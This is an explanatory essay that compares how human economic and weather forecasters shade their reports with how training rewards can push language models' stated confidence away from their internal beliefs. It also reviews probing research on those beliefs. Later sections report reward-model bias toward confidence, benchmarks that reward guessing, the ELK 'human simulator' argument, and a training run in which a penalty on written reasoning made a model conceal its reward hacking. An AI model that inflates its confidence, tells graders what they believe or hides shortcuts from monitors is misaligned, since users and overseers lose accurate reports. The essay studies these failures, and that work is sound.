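Gemmi and Valchev report that when the European Central Bank (ECB) asked participants in its anonymous survey, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one. Marinovic and colleagues mention that forecasters might also do this because they worry that the survey's editor would notice a different number. Individual overreaction and a slow-moving consensus also appear in the Blue Chip survey, which publishes forecasters' names.

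Anonymity therefore doesn't guarantee honesty if the forecaster produced the number for another audience. A comparison between named and anonymous surveys could also miss shading, because both may contain the same shaded forecasts.

### How much difference would shading make?

Gemmi and Valchev fitted their model to 13 of the quantities to estimate what forecasters would have reported if they had been honest. On average, the reward for standing out was about 0.7 times the penalty for error, compared with 0.5 in the example above. For real GDP, honest forecasts would have shown 44% of the disagreement in the published ones. This share ranged from 2% to 82% across the 13 quantities, so economists who use the survey to measure disagreement may be overstating it, in some cases greatly.

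The consensus, by contrast, seems to benefit from shading. In the earlier example, if the prior has a variance of 1, exaggeration raises each forecaster's mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.38. But it lowers the mean squared error of the average forecast from 0.22 to 0.13, because forecasters put more weight on their private signals, and the errors in those signals cancel out when many forecasts are averaged. For real GDP, Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the mean squared error of the consensus would have been 47% higher if everyone had been honest.

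These estimates depend on the model being right, but the model explains only part of the pattern. It implies a surprise coefficient of 0.13 for real GDP, compared with 0.57 in the data, and its coefficients for every other quantity are also too small. Gemmi and Valchev take this to mean their estimates are conservative. It could also mean that something besides the desire to stand out makes forecasters neglect the consensus.

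### Publicity and promotion

Laster and colleagues tested their prediction about publicity-seeking forecasters on 1,197 growth forecasts from 129 organisations. The forecasts appeared in the December issues of the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* newsletter between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter names its forecasters and honours the most accurate one at an annual dinner. Winning can be valuable. When newspapers covered Laurence Meyer's nomination to the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, they noted that his firm had twice produced the best Blue Chip forecast.

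Laster and colleagues expected independent forecasting firms to care most about publicity, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to care least. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the corporations. Banks were also close to the consensus. A forecaster's industry explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The publicity model predicts this, since a forecaster can stand out by going in either direction.

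But the independents also made the largest errors. Worse information, or unusual theories they sincerely believed, could have put their forecasts far from the consensus. Laster and colleagues accept that their evidence for strategic behaviour is indirect.

Stock analysts have a different reason to shade their forecasts. Brokerage firms earn money when people buy shares, and investment banks earn money by helping companies sell new ones, so both may prefer analysts who expect high profits. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they studied analysts' moves between the ten or so most prestigious firms and the rest.

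Accuracy and optimism both helped analysts' careers. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down from one. Among analysts of similar accuracy, those who most often predicted higher profits than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up each year, so a 90% increase would raise the rate to just over 5%.

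Accuracy seemed to matter less, and optimism more, for keeping a job at a prestigious firm when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had recently helped to sell. Accuracy also seemed to matter less during the stock-market boom of 1996 to 2000. The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of optimism.

Hong and Kubik show that employers rewarded optimism, which gives analysts a motive to shade their forecasts upward. They do not show that any analyst forecast more than they believed. Firms could get the same forecasts by promoting analysts who were sincerely optimistic. One case they describe could be read either way. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, used valuation models and would not go along with the figures that technology companies' managers gave. Merrill Lynch replaced him with Henry Blodget, who accepted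 the managers' optimistic projections. Investors would receive overly optimistic forecasts from Blodget whether or not he believed them.

### Do younger forecasters play safe?

Some models of reputation predict that young forecasters will stay close to the public view, while others predict that they will exaggerate to look talented. Hong and Kubik summarise an earlier study they did with Solomon, in which young stock analysts made less bold forecasts than older ones and were more likely to leave the profession after bold or inaccurate forecasts. Lamont found a similar difference among economists in a *Business Week* survey, which Laster and colleagues discuss. Forecasters who had been in the industry longer were more willing to depart from the consensus.

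This supports models in which young people hide unusual opinions to protect their careers. Young analysts' higher risk of losing their jobs is important evidence because it shows they had more to fear from making bold forecasts. But a new analyst might also honestly trust the consensus more than their own limited experience. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what young analysts privately believed, or to change the penalty for bold forecasts without changing what the analysts knew.

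A survey average can also mislead when it combines forecasters of different ages. If junior forecasters shade toward the consensus and senior ones shade away from it, their biases could partly cancel.

### Rain forecasts on The Weather Channel

Weather forecasts are easier to check than economic ones because forecasters issue so many of them. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 forecasts collected from the US channel's website over 14 months from November 2004. The forecasts were for 42 locations and ranged from the same day to nine days ahead.

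The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not at 30% or below, or at 100%. The most common forecast was a 20% chance of rain, and when it was given, it rained only 5.5% of the time. On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23% chance of rain, and it rained 18% of the time. Between April and September, the average forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high.

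A broadcaster might have a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain, since people who get wet without warning may be angrier than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. But Bickel and Kim suggest another cause. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited only the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then set the probabilities by making the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The software treated every probability up to 29% as dry weather, and seems to have made little distinction between them. The website could therefore have displayed a 20% chance of rain when the forecaster believed it was 5% and had chosen an accurate description, so the report would have differed from the forecaster's belief without any shading.

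The Weather Channel also rarely forecast a 50% chance of rain. Of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave 50%. People at The Weather Channel rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so these numbers came almost entirely from computers and are unlikely to reflect forecasters' dislike of sounding undecided. A long-range forecast of 60% was also far too high. It rained after only 12% to 32% of nine-day forecasts, depending on the probability announced.

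The US National Weather Service is a useful comparison for commercial forecasters because it does not need to attract viewers or advertisers. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed almost 13 million rain forecasts from the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and another company. The forecasts covered 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010.

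| Forecast | Weather Service: average forecast | Weather Service: frequency of rain | Weather Channel: average forecast | Weather Channel: frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead, October to March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| One day ahead, April to September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Three days ahead, October to March | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| Three days ahead, April to September | 15.8% | 21.9% | 19.2% | 21.8% |

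The Weather Service's forecasts were too dry on average, and most of the probabilities it used in the warmer months were not well calibrated. Part of this may be because Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, although the Weather Service usually left 10% blank too. The Weather Channel's forecasts were slightly too wet one day ahead but too dry three days ahead.

The Weather Service was still the better forecaster overall. One day ahead in the cooler months, its Brier score was 47% lower than the score from always announcing the average frequency of rain, compared with 42% lower for The Weather Channel. These scores do not show which organisation was more honest. Public employees may shade too, as the 1972 survey of Weather Service forecasters suggests. Neither study measured what the forecasters believed or varied their incentives, so the wet bias alone is poor evidence of shading.

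### Could the forecasters believe what they say?

Overconfidence can produce the same forecast as exaggeration. In the earlier contest example, the forecaster believed growth would be 3.0% but announced 3.24%. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy, but wrongly thought the private signal was 1.62 times as precise as the public information, would believe 3.24% and report it. Nobody could tell the two forecasters apart from their forecasts and the outcomes.

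Economists have argued for decades about whether forecasters shade their reports. As Laster and colleagues recount, Ehrbeck and Waldmann studied forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. For each additional 0.10 percentage points that a forecast was above the previous month's consensus, it was on average too high by an additional 0.056 to 0.079 points. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought that forecasters believed their own forecasts but were overconfident, because going so far from the consensus made them less accurate and made them look less capable. Laster and colleagues reply that a forecaster seeking publicity can accept more errors for the chance to be the only one who is right.

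The survey forecasters give public news too little weight, which lets Gemmi and Valchev rule out some explanations in which forecasters report what they believe. Bordalo and co-authors interpret overreaction as a mistake in how people form beliefs. In the usual models of this kind, people overreact to both public and private news, so a general tendency to overreact cannot be the whole explanation for the forecasts.

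Overconfidence in private information is harder to rule out, because it predicts that forecasters will neglect public news. Broer and Kohlhas favour this kind of explanation, and *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) defends it. Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge that it fits their main result, so they rely on the comparison with the Fed and on a test in which forecasters neglected the previous consensus more than the latest official data. Someone who wants to stand out has a special reason to avoid the consensus, since it shows what rivals are likely to say. But someone who sincerely thinks that rivals are poor forecasters would also trust official data more than the consensus.

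Researchers also disagree about what the data show. Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters underreact to the consensus for some quantities and overreact for others. Gemmi and Valchev attribute this mixed result to Broer and Kohlhas's equation, which used the consensus itself without subtracting each forecaster's previous prediction. A consensus of 3% is higher than expected for someone who predicted 2%, but lower than expected for someone who predicted 4%. After subtracting the previous predictions, Gemmi and Valchev found underreaction for every quantity. This strengthens the case that forecasters neglect the consensus, but doesn't settle whether they do so on purpose.

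Political loyalty is another possible source of sincere error. The *Wall Street Journal* publishes the names of the economists in its survey, so researchers can match them to political parties. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert found that when a Republican is president, Republican economists predict growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists do. The Republicans' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents. Lakdawala writes that the study used nearly 40 years of responses from more than 300 economists.

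The names make it possible to find this bias, but they also give forecasters an audience. An economist might predict strong growth to help a favoured president or to please clients who share their politics. Another might make the same forecast because they sincerely expect the president's tax cuts to work. Lower accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, because a mistaken belief and a shaded report can be wrong by the same amount.

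A better test for shading is to ask the same person for the same information in two ways. In its survey, the ECB asks forecasters for both a single prediction and the probabilities of different outcomes. Manzanares and García, in *Reporting biases and survey results*, compared the single predictions with the mean, median and mode of the same forecasters' probabilities. The single predictions tended to be more favourable, with higher growth and lower inflation than the probabilities implied.

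Overconfidence or political bias should affect both answers, so a mistaken belief alone does not explain why they differ. At least one answer must misstate what the forecaster believed at the time. This may be innocent, since most participants in this survey reuse an existing forecast and some might have written new probabilities next to an old prediction. But old predictions would be too favourable on average only if the news since then had usually been bad.

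## Which training rewards could separate a model's reports from its beliefs?

The developers of a language model choose its training reward, so we can often work out which report would get the highest reward before looking at what the model writes. Economists who study human forecasters, by contrast, usually have to guess what employers and clients reward.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader is usually a person, another model or a program, and it normally scores only the text. A stated probability of 90% therefore earns the same score whether or not it matches anything inside the model.

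### A bonus for confidence

As an illustrative case, suppose a model answers a question and states a probability *p* that its answer is right. Its reward is the Brier score with the sign reversed, which on its own would favour honesty. But the grader also likes confident answers, and adds a bonus of *b* times *p*. If the model's belief is *q*, its expected reward is

*bp* − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

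Suppose a model believes a claim has probability *q* but reports *p*, and its reward is a bonus of *b* × *p* minus a Brier penalty. Its expected reward is highest when *p* = *q* + *b*/2. If the belief is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, the best report is 0.75. Moving the report from 0.6 to 0.75 adds 0.045 to the bonus and only 0.0225 to the expected Brier penalty.

For every belief up to 85%, the same bonus makes the best report 15 percentage points higher than the belief, so a reader who knew about the bonus could subtract 15 points to recover the belief. Above 85%, the best report is always 100%, so the reader could not recover the exact belief. With a bonus of 0.8, the best report is 100% for every belief of 60% or more.

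Developers would have no reason to add this bonus on purpose, but graders who prefer confident answers could add one by accident.

### Human ratings and reward models

Training from human feedback favours honest probabilities only if the raters can tell which answers are right. Raters who know that an answer is wrong may prefer a version that admits doubt, but those who cannot check it have to judge it by how convincing it looks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites research showing that people are likely to act on wrong answers that sound confident and to double-check right answers that sound hesitant. Those findings are about users, but raters who react similarly would reward overconfidence. Raters may also reward agreement with their own opinions.

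The reward itself usually comes from a reward model, the second model that learns to predict the ratings. For each pair of responses that raters have compared, its training loss is

−log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response),

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose that two thirds of raters prefer an answer stating 90% confidence to the same answer stating 60%. The loss is lowest when the confident version scores higher by log 2, or about 0.69. A preference that a third of the raters did not share has become a bonus that every confident answer receives.

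In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias using RewardBench, a public collection of paired responses in which one is known to be better. To each response they added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3), and an instruction explaining the scale. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

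Every reward model Leng and colleagues tested had the bias, though its strength varied, and it was weaker without the instruction. They note that reward models' training data rarely contain numerical confidence scores. Raters therefore probably did not teach the bias by comparing numbers. It may have carried over from a preference for assured wording.

### Calibration before and after preference training

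The same researchers compared two public models before and after preference training. On a test of common-sense questions, the models' confidence scores were spread out before this training and mostly near the top of the scale after it.

They also trained models themselves, which gives a better view of the cause. In one version, they used ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model was scoring the stated numbers directly. These are the results for Llama3-8B on the common-sense questions, when it answered without showing any reasoning:

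| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 21% | 0.59 | 93% |
| Ordinary prompts | 76% | 17% | 0.58 | 94% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | almost 100% |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the model was overconfident at every level. After training on ordinary prompts, the model was more accurate but hardly more confident, so its calibration improved. When the reward also covered the confidence scores, the model became almost certain of everything, and its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Judging by these figures, it gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 every time on one set of mathematics problems, although only about 10% of its answers were right.

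Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six test sets after training on ordinary prompts, but rose on five when some prompts included a request to state confidence. Training with these requests had a smaller effect on another model, Mistral-7B. Preference training therefore does not always make stated confidence less accurate, and is most likely to do so when the reward model scores the confidence statement itself.

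Leng and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward model they had adjusted to prefer low confidence on bad answers. With the same prompts, Llama3-8B's ECE on the common-sense questions was 12% instead of 22%. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused much of the overconfidence. The result doesn't show that the model's reports had moved away from its beliefs, because the researchers did not measure what the model believed.

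Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Their main evidence that preference training harms calibration is still OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In that report, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

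The GPT-4 result is about token probabilities, which may change differently from stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the stated confidence of fine-tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. They attribute part of the miscalibration to the chat format, because fine-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own than when the user supplies it. Current evidence shows that preference training can inflate stated confidence, but not by how much in the most capable models.

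### Rewards for right answers

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

A reward for correctness has no direct effect on the confidence a model states. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q* whether the model writes "5% confident" or "100% confident" beside it, so the model neither gains nor loses by lying about its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from a reward for correctness, so developers have to train for it.

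This leaves stated confidence sensitive to any other influence. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.1 would have raised the best report by only 5 percentage points, because the Brier penalty grew as the report moved away from the belief. When the rest of the reward depends only on correctness, the same bonus makes 100% the best report for every belief.

Confidence can rise even without a bonus. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from answer to answer. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident.

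A possible explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful response, including words that did nothing to make it successful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure some trait of a response, such as whether it contains "90%", and let *w* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. Then

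change in the average level of the trait = covariance of *w* and *s*.

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. Suppose a model is right half the time, and writes "90%" beside 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a training step multiplies the probability of each right response by 1.2 and of each wrong response by 0.8, the share of responses containing "90%" rises from 70% to 72%. This is harmless on these questions, because the share of right answers also rises, from 50% to 60%. But the model becomes overconfident if it also starts writing "90%" more often on questions where it has not improved.

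Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation. An unrewarded trait became more common if it was positively correlated with answer quality and less common if it was negatively correlated. They then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked changes in how much incorrect hints swayed the model. They did not test stated confidence, so this explanation for the Qwen3-8B result is plausible but not established. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

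### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often have the same marking scheme. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

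Under this scheme, "I don't know" earns zero, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Admitting ignorance is therefore never the best response, whatever the model believes, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

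Developers want high benchmark scores and may choose training methods that produce them, even when the benchmark is not part of a model's training. Right-or-wrong rewards can create the same incentive directly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models often stop declining to answer after this kind of training, and that more strongly trained models attempt far more questions.

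A reader may mistake a guess without any warning for a statement of fact. But right-or-wrong marking does not penalize a model for adding a warning, as in "7 March, though I am almost certainly wrong". The argument by Kalai and colleagues therefore explains why models guess, but not, by itself, why a model would state a high probability beside the guess.

They propose telling the model a confidence target, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, so if the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. For a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2. The table compares the expected scores of a model whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right.

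| Response | Right-or-wrong | Right-or-wrong, plus 0.1 × stated confidence | 75% confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess, stating 20% | 0.20 | 0.22 | −2.20 |
| Guess, stating 100% | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2.20 |

The confidence target makes "I don't know" the best response here, but a model that answers anyway earns the same score whether it states 20% or 100% confidence.

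### Learning to say what the grader would believe

A grader can also be wrong about the facts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the non-profit Alignment Research Center asked what a model would learn from graders who are sometimes fooled. The paper's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security cameras will show. To predict this well, it may need to represent what is really happening in the vault, including whether a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

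The developers want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions using the first part's internal state. People watch the footage and supply the answers used in training.

The reporter could learn to say what the internal state implies about the diamond, making it what the Alignment Research Center calls a direct translator. Or it could become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and says that instead. If people answer every training question correctly, both kinds of reporter give the same answers and earn the same reward.

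When graders make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and the footage fools them on 20. A perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 answers, but a perfect direct translator would lose reward on those 20 for answering correctly. If a thief later fools the cameras, the model's internal state might support a 5% chance that the diamond is safe while the simulator reports 99%.

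The human simulator is like the worker in Prendergast's model who is paid for agreeing with the boss. But that worker may have only a rough idea of the boss's opinion, whereas a language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing and may be able to predict a grader's opinion very well.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents an argument, not experimental evidence, about what training might produce. The Alignment Research Center considered many ways to train a direct translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. In practice, the outcome would also depend on which reporter is easier to learn. A human simulator has to model a person as well as the vault, so a direct translator might be simpler if the system already represents the diamond clearly. But if the system's internal concepts differ greatly from ours, translating them could be harder than predicting what a person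 would say.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning, and changed what the model admitted more than it changed the model's behavior. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but only hiding the shortcut lets the model keep the reward it earns.

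The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that reward hacking was declining.

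The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training. Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Both findings come from an analysis of a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

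Probability reports could be affected in the same way as written reasoning. If a grader penalized a model for writing "I am only 40% sure", the model could avoid the penalty by finding a better answer or, usually more easily, by writing a higher number.

### Where the comparison with human forecasters fails

People reward language models and human forecasters for their reports but cannot see their beliefs. In both cases, we can often predict from the reward which way a report will differ from the belief. But the forecasters in the economic models choose a report by thinking about the reward they will receive, while a language model in ordinary use usually receives no reward when it answers a user. Training has already made some ways of answering more common than others, and the model may follow those habits without calculating anything, even when its reports look strategic.

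A firm can get optimistic forecasts by promoting analysts who are sincerely optimistic. This is the closest human comparison to reinforcement learning, which selects among responses in a similar way but also changes the model that produces them.

The economic models assume that a reward affects a forecaster's report but not their belief. But a language model's report and its internal estimate depend on many of the same parameters, so training that raises one may also raise the other without separating them.

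A reward model also differs from the clients in the reputation models, who learn to expect shading and adjust how they interpret forecasts. It usually stays the same throughout a training run, so it keeps giving the same bonus for confidence however often the model being trained expresses it. This may be why Llama3-8B's confidence rose almost to the top of the scale.

Forecasting contests can give entrants an incentive to exaggerate, but training that compares responses with one another does not necessarily do the same. GRPO, a common method, takes each response's reward and subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. This subtraction does not reward a response for being unusual, so with a proper score, an honest probability still has the highest expected reward.

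Changing the incentive in the prompt can reveal shading, but a trained-in bias might stay the same whatever the incentive. To find such a bias, researchers would need to train copies of a model with different rewards, as Leng and colleagues did, and also measure whether each copy's belief had changed.

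## Do stated probabilities disagree with a model's internal representations?

Language models often state higher probabilities than their internal activations seem to support. For example, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to forecast the news. When the model gave an answer a probability of 93%, the answer was right only 70% of the time, while a probe on the model's activations gave estimates close to the true rates. But the probe was trained on tens of thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, so it could have learned to predict how often the model is right without detecting anything the model believes.

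### How researchers train and read a probe

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. Information moves only forward through the text, so the list at the last word of "The earth is round" can reflect the whole sentence. To train a probe, researchers give the model many statements that they have labelled true or false. For each statement, they record the list at one position and one layer, without changing the model.

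The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*),

where each *h* is an activation, each *w* is a weight and *b* is the constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The total would be 0.8, which σ converts to a probability of 69%. Real models have thousands of activations at each position.

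Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p* for each true statement and −log(1 − *p*) for each false one. This is the logarithmic score, so a probe scores best when its probabilities match how often the statements are true. Researchers can also train a probe to judge the model's own answers by labelling each answer right or wrong. They then test the probe on questions it was not trained on.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer. A probe that performs poorly may therefore be reading the wrong token.

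### Probes trained without labels

Labels limit researchers to questions whose answers they already know. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Researchers give the model pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and train a probe that assigns a probability to each, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training reduces

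(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Neither term depends on which statement is true.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that Burns and colleagues often exceeded 80% accuracy with this method, slightly better than the models' own answers. But accuracy was 62% with GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

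Training pushes the probabilities from this method toward 0 and 1, so they don't measure the model's degree of belief. Giving the two statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 produces a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 produces a loss of 0.0001, however unsure the model is. At best, the probe shows which of the two statements the model treats as true.

The probe may not track truth even when its loss is low. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and their negations 0.04 or less.

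Burns and colleagues anticipated this problem and adjusted the activations to hide the grammatical difference, but the same adjustment failed here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the adjustment works, the most prominent remaining difference between the statements may not be knowledge.

### Disagreements in two early models

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first detailed comparisons of probes and model answers. It tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very small by current standards, on three sets of two-option questions. The probes were linear and trained on labelled examples. A model's answer was whichever option had the higher token probability, so the study did not examine probabilities the models stated in writing.

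| Questions | GPT2-XL: answers | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: answers | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True or false claims (CREAK) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were more accurate in every case. Other researchers had suggested that such models "lie", since they seem to know the right answer and give the wrong one. Liu and colleagues instead sorted the disagreements into three classes:

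- In **confabulation**, the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain.
- In **deception**, the model is confident in the wrong answer and the probe is confident in the right one. The researchers kept this name from earlier work but say it implies no intention to deceive.
- In **heterogeneity**, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

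Most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions of the "deception" kind were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result, so poor wording in the prompt may explain the widest gap in the study.

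Two further tests suggest that the probes were not simply revealing what the models believed. When the researchers averaged the probe's probabilities with the model's, accuracy rose above the probe's own in four of six cases, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, as they had trained the probe. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Training on correct answers therefore probably explains much of the probe's original lead.

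### A forecasting model that was right less often than it said

Sarfati and colleagues studied probabilities that a model wrote in its answers, mainly using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast real events. A typical question is where a court will hold a particular hearing, and the prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The prompt also specifies that a version of the Brier score will determine the model's reward. This scoring rule is proper, so the instructions gave the model no incentive to inflate its confidence.

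The researchers sampled ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. Their probe was more elaborate than the linear one described above. It summarised how one layer's activations varied together over the prompt and the reasoning, then took a weighted sum of that summary.

The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were close to the true rates below 50% but much too high above that. Forecasts stated at 75% came true 44% of the time, and those stated at 93% came true 70% of the time.

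But the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.756, and that of the stated probabilities was 0.758. The results were different for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on similar questions:

| Model | ECE: probe | ECE: stated | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
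| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Part of the GLM probes' advantage in AUROC could come from the written reasoning, which sometimes contained a draft of the answer or its probability. When the researchers removed forecasts with such drafts, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the model's stated probabilities. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining difference of about 0.06 was not statistically significant.

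### Would recalibrating the stated numbers do as well?

Someone with a record of the forecasting model's past performance could correct its stated probabilities without a probe. If forecasts stated at 93% had come true 70% of the time, they would replace 93% with 70%, and correct every other stated probability the same way. Comparing the probe with these corrected numbers is fairer, because both then draw on marked answers.

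Sarfati and colleagues did not try this correction on the forecasts, but it would probably remove most of the probe's advantage for Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The stated probabilities already ordered the forecasts as well as the probe did, and a correction that preserves their order leaves AUROC essentially unchanged. The model's 93% seems to contain the same information as the probe's 70% on a different scale, as would be expected if training had biased the model toward high numbers.

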